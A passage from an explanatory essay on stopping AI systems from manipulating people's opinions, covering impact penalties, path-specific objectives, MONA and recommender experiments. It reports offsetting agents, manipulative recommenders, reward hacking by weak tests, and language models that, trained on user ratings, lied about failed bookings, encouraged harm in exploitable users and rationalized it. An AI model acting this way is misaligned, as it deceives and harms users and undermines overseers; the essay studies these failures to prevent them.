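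The rule could still allow the kind of drift that ruins the pacifist. Each method she accepts might lead her, by permitted steps, to accept a slightly worse one. Holding the recommender to M₀ forever would prevent this, but it would tie her to an opinion she may have good reasons to abandon. A compromise would let her revise the list only when the recommender had no part in the change, for example after talking to friends. Enforcing that would require a record of what led her to each revision, and her current preferences don't contain one.

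## Penalties on the change in a person's state

Designers could do without a record of causes if it were enough to limit how much an AI changes people. They could then apply an impact penalty to a person. At each step t, the AI would receive

rₜ − β · d(hₜ, bₜ)

This is essentially the formula that Krakovna and colleagues used to protect the vase. The task reward rₜ, the distance d and the weight β play the same roles as before, but hₜ is now the state of a person, meaning their beliefs, tastes or opinions written as numbers, and bₜ is a baseline for that person.

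The designer has to choose a baseline, a measure of distance and a weight for the penalty. If the weight is too low, the AI can change people a great deal and still gain more reward than it loses to the penalty. If it is too high, the AI does nothing, because almost any useful conversation changes what someone thinks. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the system behaves as they want. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that the range of suitable weights may be so narrow that a single reduction takes the system from doing nothing to doing harm.

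### Three baselines for one opinion

Suppose Rosa's town is planning a tram line, and she rates the plan from −10 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour). She starts at 0. Then a leaflet falsely claims the tram will double local taxes. On her own, Rosa would believe the claim, drop to −4 and refuse to discuss the tram again. But she asks a news assistant whether the claim is true. The assistant, which earns a reward for answering, shows her the budget, and she stays at 0. A week later, a neighbour who uses a wheelchair tells her what the tram would mean for him, and she moves to 3.

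If the baseline is Rosa's *starting state*, it stays at 0. Once she reaches 3, the assistant is penalised for a distance of 3 at every step, even though the neighbour changed her mind. This gives the assistant an incentive to hold her opinion fixed, either by talking her back down to 0 or by keeping her from hearing about disabled passengers.

Krakovna and colleagues produced this behaviour in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent has to reach a certain square, and it can get there equally fast with or without touching the dish. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is taking the customer's food, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Two of the three penalties tested with a starting-state baseline lowered the score to 0, because eating the sushi is an irreversible change and the agent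 prevented it.

An assistant can have a similar effect on people even without such a penalty. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models users whose neighbours pull their values towards the local average, while their personal assistants pull them back towards a stored model of what they used to value. An assistant that kept choosing news for the undecided Rosa might slow any change in her views in this way, although nobody had designed it to.

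The *inaction* baseline is the state Rosa would be in if the assistant had never acted. It allows for changes that would have happened anyway, so the agent in the sushi restaurant leaves the dish alone. But Rosa would be at −4 without the assistant and is now at 3, so the distance is 7. The assistant has already received its reward for answering her question, and it can now reduce the penalty by convincing her that the leaflet was right after all.

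This is called *offsetting*, and Krakovna and colleagues also produced it in a test where a vase on a conveyor belt breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. With several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. An agent with no penalty behaved almost perfectly. In Rosa's case, offsetting would undo both the assistant's good work and the change Rosa made by listening to her neighbour.

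The inaction baseline also misses harm that would have happened anyway, as with Elsa's enthusiastic neighbour. The assistant could therefore tell Rosa the same lie as the leaflet and still be at distance zero.

The *stepwise inaction* baseline is recalculated at every step. It is the state Rosa would be in if the assistant had acted as it did until now and then done nothing on this step. The assistant is penalised once for the difference its answer makes. From then on, Rosa knows the truth about the taxes in the baseline too, so the assistant gains nothing by deceiving her again. It isn't penalised for the neighbour's influence, because that would happen whether or not the assistant did anything that day. This baseline avoided both kinds of bad behaviour in the experiments, and researchers still use it, for example in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025).

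Its weakness is that it misses delayed effects. Suppose the assistant signs Rosa up for an angry newsletter that will gradually bring her opinion down to −6. The assistant gets no penalty that day, because her opinion hasn't changed yet. It gets no penalty when the issues arrive either, because by then they would arrive even if it did nothing that day. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by simulating the future from both states, so the assistant is penalized on the first day for the difference between where Rosa's opinion would end up with the subscription and without it.

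But once the assistant has incurred the penalty, it has no reason to cancel the subscription if it turns out to be doing harm. If the distance counts changes in both directions, cancelling would even bring a second penalty, since it would move Rosa away from where she was heading. The penalty that gives the assistant no reason to undo its good work therefore also gives it no reason to undo its mistakes. Lindner and colleagues discuss a similar case in which a robot goes shopping and leaves the front door open, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door. They conclude that offsetting is an unsolved problem and that designers need a new baseline that would let the robot close the door but not put the rescued vase back on the belt.

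They suggest using a causal model. The AI would have to leave in place whatever follows from completing its task, but it could reverse its other effects. Rosa's accurate belief about taxes follows from the task of answering her question, but her anger at the newsletter doesn't. Telling the two apart requires knowing what caused each, and a penalty on distance was supposed to make that kind of information unnecessary.

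Doing nothing is also not always a harmless default. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI driving a car on a motorway, where inaction means a crash. An assistant may harm someone who has come to rely on it in a crisis if it suddenly stops replying. The designer could choose a better default, but that requires knowing what a good assistant would do.

Other people complicate every baseline. If the penalty covers whatever people do in response to the AI, the AI has a reason to control them. If the designer exempts changes that other people bring about, the assistant can influence Rosa through her brother without penalty. The designer then has to determine whether the brother acted on his own or at the assistant's prompting, which is the original problem with the brother in Rosa's place.

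### What counts as distance

Early researchers on impact penalties looked for a measure of distance that would suit any environment. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states of the world, compared with the baseline. Breaking a hundred vases closes off more states than breaking one, so it receives a larger penalty. *Attainable utility*, which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed, instead measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals other than its own. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that these measures still apply mainly to simple settings such as grid worlds, partly because they require the agent to observe the state of the world. Nobody can observe a person's opinions in that way.

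Relative reachability penalizes changes that are hard for the *agent* to reverse. In the version that ignores how long a reversal takes, a change the agent can reverse gets no penalty. An AI persuasive enough to turn Rosa against the tram and back again at will would then get no penalty for turning her against it, even if she could never have returned to her earlier view on her own. To protect Rosa, the measure would have to depend on what she can reverse by herself.

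A blog post, *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, argues that differences between states of the world are the wrong thing to measure. Losing your keys or swallowing a pill that makes murder seem acceptable changes very little in the physical world but matters a great deal to you. According to the post, people consider something a big deal when it changes how well they can get what they want.

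Applying this idea to people requires choosing whose estimate to use. Readers of the post pointed out that an AI that tries to preserve how well people expect to do has an incentive to deceive them. If someone is about to drive off a cliff, realizing it would sharply lower his estimate of his prospects, so the AI has reason to distract him. Using the AI's own estimate avoids this but requires the AI to know what the person really wants. The pill is also a problem for this approach, because someone who has taken it may be able to get what he now wants.

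Most penalties designed for people use something simpler, such as the difference between two scores, but the result still depends on what the scores measure. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that people who kept their original answer after seeing an AI's response had often become more or less sure of it. If Rosa would have voted for the tram with 90% confidence and would now vote for it with 55%, a measure based only on her vote shows no change.

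A penalty on distance can also favour the wrong change, because a large change is not always a bad one. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. A penalty on how far Rosa's opinion moves has the same defect, because it can penalise an AI more for correcting a large error than for introducing a small one.

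### Letting information through

One proposal from an online forum for AI alignment researchers is meant to separate information from other kinds of influence. It relies on an idealized form of a person's judgment called *HCH*, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person, say Rosa, has a machine that answers any question exactly as she would if she had such a machine herself. She can hand part of a difficult question to the machine, which answers as a Rosa who can hand smaller parts to her own machine, and so on. HCH's answers are supposed to approximate what Rosa would conclude if she could think about a question for as long as she liked.

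The proposal is that an action a has little influence on Rosa, apart from conveying information x, if

HCH(q)|a ≈ HCH(x, q)|null

for a wide range of questions q. On the left, the AI takes the action, and Rosa's idealized judgment then answers the question. On the right, the AI does nothing, but the question comes with the information attached. If the two sets of answers are nearly the same, the information accounts for nearly everything the action did to her judgment.

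Suppose the assistant tells Rosa that the tram will cost far more than she thought, and her considered answer to "Should the town build it?" changes from yes to no. That would be a large change when measured against an ordinary inaction baseline. Under the HCH condition, the Rosa on the right learns the cost as well. If she also answers no, there is no difference to penalize.

Suppose the assistant gave her the same figure after weeks of flattery that left her inclined to defer to it on everything. Her answer about the tram might still match. But the questions can also cover her view of the assistant, such as whether it should handle her correspondence. On those, the flattered Rosa would probably disagree with the Rosa who only received the figure.

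The condition doesn't rule out manipulative information. An assistant that showed Rosa every tram project that went over budget and none that succeeded would pass, because the Rosa on the right would see the same one-sided list. The proposal's author accepted this and hoped at least to reduce the problem to manipulation that works through the content of a text. That would be progress, since another person can read the text and look for what is missing.

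Nobody knows how to compute HCH for a real person. One commenter asked why an AI that could do so shouldn't just ask HCH what to do. The author replied that it might be easier to show that a plan affects Rosa's judgment only through certain information than to work out what her judgment would be. We can often tell that a plain printed timetable influences people through what is written on it, without knowing what they will decide. The author offered this only as an intuition, and it is much less obvious for a long conversation.

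A more basic objection is that if any x can be used, the condition would permit coercion whenever persuasion would have worked. Suppose the AI threatens Rosa until she supports the tram, and some argument that it never gave her would have had the same effect. The AI can choose that argument as x, and the two sides match. By the same reasoning, the cult would count as having done nothing wrong to Elsa if a sufficiently good essay about jazz would have won her over.

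The obvious fix is to require that x be the information the action actually conveyed. This would exclude the unused argument, but it would make the test partly historical, because an examiner would need to know what the AI told Rosa as well as how her judgment differs between two situations.

Another commenter worried that an AI might manipulate people heavily, use them for its own purposes, and then get them to answer the questions in the normal way before anyone checks the answers. The commenter suggested that impact might be more like the total distance someone travels than the distance between where they start and finish.

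### Displacement and path length

If h₀, h₁, …, h_T are Rosa's scores over time, her *displacement* is |h_T − h₀|, the gap between her first and last scores. Her *path length* is the sum of |hₜ − hₜ₋₁| over all steps, which counts every change in her score.

Suppose an AI moves Rosa from 0 to 5 just before a referendum on the tram and back to 0 afterwards. Her path length is 10, but her displacement is 0, so a measure that compares only her first and last scores is also 0, even though the AI may have changed her vote.

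The total penalty also depends on the baseline. Suppose Rosa would have stayed at 0 if left alone, and the AI is penalized after every step. With an inaction baseline, the penalty is 5 for each step she spends at 5 and nothing once she is back at 0, so the AI has a reason to bring her back quickly. With a stepwise baseline that compares only immediate effects, the penalty is 5 for moving her up and 5 for moving her back, for a total of 10, the same as her path length. In general, when nothing else is moving a person, the stepwise penalties add up to the length of the path along which the AI has moved them.

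Path length therefore solves the referendum problem, but it also penalizes changes of mind that come from learning. Suppose that Rosa investigates the tram properly. The council's case moves her from 0 to 4, an economist's criticism takes her down to −2, a visit to a city with a good tram network brings her up to 3, and an article about that city's debts leaves her at 1. Her path length is 4 + 6 + 5 + 2 = 17. If the AI had instead moved her from 0 to 5 with one hidden push, her path length would have been only 5.

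| What happens to Rosa | Scores | Displacement | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI moves her before the vote and back afterwards | 0, 5, 0 | 0 | 10 |
| The AI gives her one hidden push | 0, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| She reads one honest and convincing report | 0, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| She investigates and changes her mind several times | 0, 4, −2, 3, 1 | 1 | 17 |

A limit on path length strict enough to forbid the hidden push would also forbid the investigation. Combining the two measures doesn't help, because the hidden push and the honest report get identical results on both. They also have identical scores at every step, so no other calculation based on those scores could distinguish them.

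Training an AI to keep path lengths short could make it a worse teacher. An assistant that guided Rosa through her investigation would be penalized for all 17 points of movement, but for only 4 if it gave her just the council's case. It would avoid the penalty entirely if it presented everything so blandly that she never moved.

Path length also depends on how often researchers ask. If they interview Rosa only before the campaign and after the referendum, both scores are 0, and so is her path length. Asking her every day makes her path length too high, because people's answers vary a little for no particular reason. If her answers differ by one point on average from one day to the next, thirty daily interviews produce a path length of 29 even if her opinion never changes.

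### A recommender that pays for changing its users

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues tested a penalty of this kind on a simulated recommender system. Their method has to predict how a new recommender would change people before anyone uses it, so they trained a neural network to predict how preferences develop from records of what simulated users had seen and chosen. They used 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each, three quarters for training and the rest for checking the predictions. The data did not include the users' actual preferences, so the network had to infer them from the choices.

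Carroll and colleagues then needed a baseline. They call a change in preferences "safe" if there is no particular reason to worry about it, and they treat large departures from safe changes as warning signs. One baseline, which they describe as very crude, is the user's initial preferences. Another is the *natural preference shift*, which is ideally how people's preferences would develop if they had access to all the available content and could take it all in. Nobody can observe such people, so the researchers approximated the natural shift with the preferences users develop when given random recommendations.

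The distance measure is based on engagement, which in the simulation means how much a user values the item they choose. The researchers took the items users chose under a given recommender and asked how much the same users would have valued them with their initial preferences, and with the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. If a recommender has made someone enthusiastic about videos they would otherwise have disliked, engagement is high by their current preferences and low by the other two.

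The penalized recommender learned to maximize the sum of all three values, with equal weight on each. In one set of tests, it trained directly on the simulated users, and the researchers calculated the results with full knowledge of how those users' preferences changed. They call these the oracle results. For recommenders that optimize for the long term, they were:

| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Without penalty | With penalty |
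|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Combined score | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the recommender moved users' preferences away from where they started and gathered them in one region, where users were easier to satisfy. With it, preferences stayed much closer to both baselines, and engagement fell by about 30%. The combined score more than doubled, but that is weaker evidence than it seems, because the penalized recommender was trained to maximize that score. The result shows that a recommender can learn to avoid large departures from the baselines with a moderate loss of engagement, but judging whether users were better off would require a separate standard.

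The penalized recommender's items were also worth more when judged by users' initial preferences (6.21) than by their current ones (5.28). Carroll and colleagues included the natural shift partly to avoid tying people to their initial preferences, but those preferences still had equal weight.

A real company wouldn't know its users' true preferences, so the researchers also trained and evaluated recommenders with the learned model. The penalty still worked when these recommenders were tested on the simulated users' true preferences. The combined score was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The learned model ranked the two correctly, and its estimate of 15.15 for the penalized recommender was close, but it estimated 7.17 for the other, more than twice the true value. The model was therefore less accurate about the recommender that changed people more, which is the one a regulator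 would most want to know about.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that recommenders would benefit from manipulating users, and that real people's preferences probably develop in more complicated ways. The natural shift also depends on what users are shown. Even with random recommendations, the simulated users' preferences drifted, in the opposite direction from the one in which the other recommenders pushed them. A random selection reflects whatever is in the catalogue, so if most of the videos on a site promote gambling, the "natural" user will see many of them.

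The metric tracks users over time, so it is more informative than a single score at the end, but it doesn't measure why their preferences changed. In the simulation, each item is just a list of numbers that determines how much a given user will value it. An honest documentary and one with invented quotations could have the same numbers. If users chose them equally often and changed in the same way afterwards, the penalty would be the same for both.

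### Later versions

Some later work gives users themselves the job of limiting the change. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models someone who begins with opinion x₀ and receives recommendations with slant u₀. If she clicks on everything, her opinion eventually settles at

ηx₀ + (1 − η)u₀

where η, a number between 0 and 1, reflects how strongly she is attached to her original opinion. With η = 0.6, someone who starts at 0 and sees only content at 1 ends up at 0.4. She can instead reduce her clicking to keep her drift below a limit that she chooses. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) adds the influence of other people and finds that users can still prevent long-run drift due to the recommendations, but only by consuming less content.

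Letting users set the limit is an improvement, since a person who wants to explore can choose a loose one. But both models measure drift from the initial opinion, so by their measure a user who clicks on an excellent article and changes her mind has drifted as far as one who fell for a hoax.

*Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) uses something closer to an inaction baseline. It defines drift as a gradual and often unnoticed move from a baseline to a condition that would not typically arise without the AI. Its examples include growing acceptance of conspiracy theories and no longer checking what an AI writes. Most people who learn calculus from an AI tutor also reach a state they wouldn't have reached alone. Under this definition, they differ from people who drift into conspiracy theories because they usually notice that they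 are learning, which is a fact about how the change happened.

Kanwal and Tran replace the penalty with fixed limits. Their *bounded influence* constraint compares the preferences a person would be expected to have under the AI's policy with those expected under a baseline policy. It caps both the gap between them at each step and the sum of the gaps over all steps. A high enough reward can outweigh a penalty, but it doesn't allow the AI to exceed these limits.

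However, the budget brings back the problem of offsetting. Suppose it is 20 points, and on the first day an AI teaches someone something that permanently moves her preferences 2 points from the baseline. After ten days the lesson has used up the budget, and the AI can stay within it only if she forgets what she learned. The constraint also compares expected preferences, so opposite effects can cancel out. If the AI is equally likely to push someone 5 points up or 5 points down, her expected preference doesn't change, so the gap is zero.

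Kanwal and Tran's most useful suggestion is to allow baselines other than inaction. For an AI that teaches, the appropriate comparison may be a human tutor. With that baseline, a pupil who learns from the AI what she would have learned from the tutor uses up none of the budget, however long she remembers it. They also note that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's preferences are already heading somewhere harmful. In the case of addiction, staying close to that baseline means leaving someone addicted.

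Using a good tutor as the baseline brings in a judgment about which influences are acceptable, but only through their results. An AI that got pupils to value hard work by making them feel guilty would be at distance zero from a tutor who did it by giving them interesting problems. Kanwal and Tran partly make up for this with a separate constraint that rules out an AI expected to increase the factual errors that shape a person's preferences. This would stop an assistant from repeating the leaflet's claim about taxes to Rosa, but it wouldn't rule out the use of guilt, which need not involve false beliefs about the facts.

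Another limitation of penalties, whatever the baseline, is that they penalize changing people without removing the reward for it. If moving Rosa by 5 points brings a recommender 8 points of extra engagement and the weight β is 1, the recommender still gains 3 points by moving her once, after subtracting the stepwise penalty. A higher weight would prevent this but would also penalize honest explanations more heavily. Path-specific objectives are meant to remove the reward for acting through her opinions.

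## Removing the AI's incentive to act through the person's mind

A recommender that earned 8 points of engagement by moving Rosa's opinion of the tram still came out 3 points ahead after a 5-point penalty. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose leaving the 8 points out of its reward. Their method trains the AI only on the part of its effect on reward that does not pass through Rosa's opinion, without scoring that opinion or limiting how far it may move.

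### What an AI has reason to control

The method starts from a *causal influence diagram*, which shows how an AI's decisions affect its reward. Points in the diagram stand for the AI's decisions, its rewards, and anything else that matters, such as Rosa's opinion. An arrow means one thing directly affects another. For a simple recommender that earns a reward whenever Rosa watches a video, one arrow runs from the recommendation to her opinion and another from her opinion to what she watches. A third runs directly from the recommendation to what she watches, since a good video may hold her attention whatever she thinks about trams.

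An AI has a *control incentive* over a variable if changing that variable is a means to more reward. This requires arrows leading from the AI's decision to the variable and on to the reward, as they do for Rosa's opinion. Whether the incentive exists, and how strong it is, also depends on the size of these effects. If her opinion made no difference to what she watched, the recommender would gain nothing by changing it. Formally, the incentive exists if an AI that already acts optimally could get a different reward by also setting the variable independently.

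*Agent Incentives* (2021), which introduced this definition, shows that the diagram has to reflect the real causes. An engineer who left out the arrow from Rosa's opinion to her viewing would wrongly conclude that the recommender had no incentive to influence that opinion.

Many control incentives are harmless, so Farquhar and colleagues are concerned only with a *delicate state*, a part of the world that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. One example they give is a person's political beliefs. There may be no acceptable way to rank political views, and even if there were, people might not trust a company's engineers to write it down. Other states are delicate for legal or practical reasons. The law may forbid a trading program from deliberately influencing a market price, and an AI that can alter its own reward mechanism can escape any penalty for doing so.

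### A reward calculated for an uninfluenced person

Let R be the AI's total reward, a the action it is considering, and h(a) the person's state after that action. Ordinary training looks for the action with the highest expected value of

R(a, h(a))

The action can raise this reward directly or by changing the person. A *path-specific objective* removes the second possibility by using a default action, ā, to work out the person's state:

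R(a, h(ā))

The AI still gets credit for the direct effects of a, but the reward is what it would have earned from a person whom only the default action had affected. Nothing the AI chooses can alter h(ā), so it gains nothing by changing her. The designer has to:

1. decide which parts of the world are delicate and draw the causal influence diagram;
2. choose a default action and assume a policy for the AI's later decisions;
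3. estimate how the delicate state would develop after the default action;
4. calculate the reward for each available action with the delicate state held to that course;
5. train the AI to choose the action with the highest result.

Suppose a recommender can show Rosa a documentary about trams or a video claiming that the tram will ruin the town. The documentary earns 3 points of engagement tonight and leaves her as she was, so her viewing over the next month adds 1 more point. The alarming video earns 2 tonight, but it makes her angry, and she then watches angry videos that add 8 more.

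| | Tonight | Next month, as the video leaves her | Next month, if left alone | Ordinary total | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Alarming video | 2 | 8 | 1 | 10 | 3 |

Ordinary training favours the alarming video, while the path-specific objective favours the documentary.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the person's natural course. The most principled is a *policy baseline*, which simulates how she would develop if a trustworthy policy made the recommendations. If designers can't simulate that, they can use a *state baseline*, a rule for how such a state usually changes by itself. The crudest is a *fixed state*, which assumes that she stays as she is. Whichever they use, the estimate must not depend on the action the AI actually takes. If they estimated Rosa's natural course by observing her after the alarming video,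 the AI would again have an incentive to act through her mind.

Several older proposals are versions of the same idea. For example, rewarding a recommender according to a frozen model of its user's preferences uses a fixed-state baseline. The penalty that Carroll and colleagues tested in 2022 also valued items by estimated natural preferences, but it still rewarded the recommender for engagement that came from changed preferences.

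Ward, Everitt and colleagues say that an AI with an impact penalty tries not to influence the person, whereas a path-specific AI doesn't try to influence her. A path-specific AI gains nothing by keeping Rosa's opinion the same, so it has no reason to stop her from hearing her neighbour's case for the tram.

### Pushing someone into the river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gets it there late, for a reward of 1. The short path is worth 10, but the agent can't take it while a person is blocking the way. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward but opens the short path.

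An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, earning a total of 10. For the path-specific agent, the person's position is the delicate state, and its reward is calculated as if the person were still on the path. It gains nothing by barging, so it takes the long path and earns 1. The low score is intended, because the reward leaves out something the designers care about. To show this, the researchers also scored the agents with a corrected reward that subtracts 11 for barging.

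| Agent | Behaviour | Reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, acting at random 10% of the time | Usually takes the long path, but takes the short one after an accidental push | 1.43 | 0.9 |

In a case this simple, the designers could just penalize barging. The method is meant for states such as political beliefs, for which nobody can write down the corrected reward.

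The last row shows that the agent responds to changes it had no incentive to cause. If the person is already in the river, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what people would want, since the agent adapts to the world as it is. But the agent has no reason to pull the person out. Likewise, if a leaflet has already made Rosa furious, a path-specific recommender has no incentive to make her angrier, but it may go on serving the angry videos she now likes.

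### Preferences that drift anyway

The researchers also tested the method on a simulated recommendation service with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. The recommenders were small neural networks that learned to predict which articles users would click on. Clicking made users return more often, and being shown a topic made them more interested in it, whether or not they clicked. Every ten steps of the 2,000-step simulation, copies of the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful, which favoured recommenders that had made their users more predictable.

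Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the recommenders to try to influence loyalty, because a service can earn loyalty by being good. They then changed the scores that determined which recommenders were replaced, using preferences estimated by each of the three methods. Averaged over 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. The recommenders lost no meaningful accuracy, and loyalty changed about as fast as before. The extra calculations added less than 15% to the training time.

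The researchers compared this with an earlier method that keeps moving recommenders between groups of users, so that each recommender is less likely to benefit from changes it has caused in users. The method seemed to work at first but eventually led to more drift, because it made the recommenders more accurate, and accurate recommenders show people the same topics more often.

Even random recommendations caused some drift, because people in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Removing the incentive therefore isn't enough to make a system safe. The delicate state also has to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. The researchers compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone uses it as a mallet.

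They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while many influences pull them in different directions. But they also say this could fail if the content that best fits someone's current outlook happens to radicalize them. Suppose the alarming video earned 4 points tonight instead of 2, simply because it was well made. Its path-specific total would be 5, against 4 for the documentary, so the recommender would show it and Rosa would end up just as angry. Nobody knows how to prove that a state is stable, though one example like this is enough to show that it isn't. Ward and colleagues also note that path-specific objectives don't prevent echo chambers.

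### The AI's reasons and the person's

A path-specific objective therefore concerns the AI's reasons for acting. Two recommenders could show Rosa the same false video, one because her anger increases its reward and the other because the video is popular. Only the first has the incentive that the method removes. The recommender's reason is a narrow part of the causal history of her anger. It doesn't show whether she weighed the claim or panicked, and she has much the same complaint about the video in both cases.

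The method also makes no distinction between good and bad ways of changing the delicate state. If a pupil's beliefs are delicate, a tutoring system gets no reward for improving exam results by teaching the pupil something. The designer could exempt knowledge of mathematics and protect only political opinions, but Rosa's opinion of the tram depends partly on what she knows about its budget. To reward explanations but not scare stories, the designer would need to separate two routes through her mind, which is harder than drawing one point labelled "opinion".

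The reward is also hard to calculate. Suppose a recommendation leads Rosa to subscribe to a channel. The reward should include the subscription's effect on what she watches but exclude its gradual effect on her opinions. Calculating it therefore requires knowing how much Rosa would watch if she subscribed but had the opinions she would have had without subscribing. Randomly assigning people to subscribe or not can't show this, because those who subscribe also undergo the subscription's effects on their opinions. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, for this reason, experiments can't in general identify path-specific effects that extend over more than one step. Designers can calculate these effects in a simulation or estimate them with further assumptions, but the accuracy of the result then depends on the simulation or the assumptions.

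Real applications also require someone to divide a person's mind into variables, observe them at least partly, and make the moral decision about which are delicate. Most work has therefore used small models. For example, *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, 2023) applied path-specific objectives to deception in two simple games.

### Plans that take more than one step

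A later method shortens the AI's planning horizon, which avoids the need to model the person's state. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues train an AI to maximize only the reward for its current step. An overseer adds to that reward for steps that seem likely to be useful later, without seeing how they turn out. The AI can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer. The researchers prove that such an AI has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

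In one test, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training produced tests so simple that almost any code would pass, while MONA produced more useful tests and better code. A recommender trained with MONA would have no incentive to sign Rosa up for a newsletter today so that she clicks more next month. It would still have an incentive to flatter her if flattery earns immediate approval. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't solve this kind of *sycophancy*, which means telling people what they want to hear, and that an incentive to manipulate the overseer remains.

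How much the horizon matters is clear from a mathematical model in Oberman (2026), *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*. An AI can only give advice, and a person follows it some fraction ε of the time. That fraction changes according to

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(mₜ)(1 − εₜ)

where η(mₜ) is how much the AI's message mₜ builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If the AI earns a reward for approval in each round, spending some rounds on building reliance is an investment that pays off only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the best strategy for the AI is never to do this in conversations of fifteen rounds, but it becomes worthwhile at sixteen. Wiping the AI's memory often enough removes the incentive, but it doesn't restore what the person has already lost.

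Oberman also points out that a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway. A test that checks whether each message changes the person's behaviour would miss this. The model describes a person who sometimes obeys advice, and leaves out people who learn from it and form plans of their own. But it shows that identical rewards can be safe in short conversations and unsafe in long ones.

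### Acting as if on purpose

An incentive doesn't always lead to the behaviour it favours. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and David Krueger proposed a definition that covers both incentive and behaviour. The abstract calls a system manipulative if it behaves as though it had an incentive to change someone and was acting on that incentive intentionally and covertly. The revised text treats incentive, intent, covertness and harm as separate axes and explains the problems with including each in a definition.

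Knowing how a system was trained helps auditors decide what to look for. If a company rewards its chatbot for approval, an auditor can check for flattery before any user complains. But a system may not act on an incentive if it had too little training or never tried the rewarded behaviour. A language model can also behave manipulatively without an incentive, because it learns from human writing, which contains plenty of guilt trips and false promises. A path-specific objective would not remove habits that a model picked up this way.

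Requiring that the system act *as if intentionally* distinguishes a pattern of behavior from an accident. A chatbot that once gives Rosa a wrong figure for the tram's cost has made a mistake. If it gives wrong figures whenever they win approval, and correct ones otherwise, it is behaving as though it had a plan. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* discusses one account on which a system intends an action if it had alternatives and none was better according to its own world model and goals. Researchers usually can't determine a neural network's world model or goals by inspecting it. A more practical approach is to change how people respond and check whether the system adapts. If flattery stopped working on Rosa and the chatbot switched to making her feel guilty, that would be good evidence that it was pursuing the effect on her.

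The word *covertly* excludes open persuasion, so it doesn't count as manipulation when a chatbot tells Rosa it thinks she should support the tram and gives its reasons. Covertness is hard to measure, because asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes, and even the designers may not understand what the system does. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) also gives open guilt trips as an example of manipulation that a test for covertness can miss.

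The definition requires neither harm nor a particular end state, so it would cover a hidden nudge that benefits the person and an attempt that fails, like Irving's attempts to make Tonya doubt her memory. This makes it a historical test, but most of the relevant history is the AI's. Only the covertness criterion depends on what the person understood.

### What models learn from approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which training gave language models an incentive to act through the person's mind. The researchers took a version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in conversations with 128,000 starting points. Some users treated the model as a therapist, some wanted help with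 a booking or advice about a risky choice, and others asked about politics.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When a booking failed, for example, the user couldn't see the error and gave a bad rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip wasn't such a good idea. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.

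The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning they gave good ratings to replies that encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when these users were just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else suitable advice. In one comparison, the model encouraged one user but not another who differed only in character traits. This is close to the practical test for intent, since the model's behaviour changed with what would earn a good rating. The problem is also hard to find, because an auditor who read 100 random conversations would have about a 13% chance of seeing none with a gameable user.

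Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding standard safety data, even up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task it taught the model to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't change, and adding safety data could improve them without making the model much safer. Training on user ratings also increased harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

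When the researchers let a trained model write out private reasoning before it replied, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Auditors therefore can't rely on a model's stated reasons to learn what its training rewarded.

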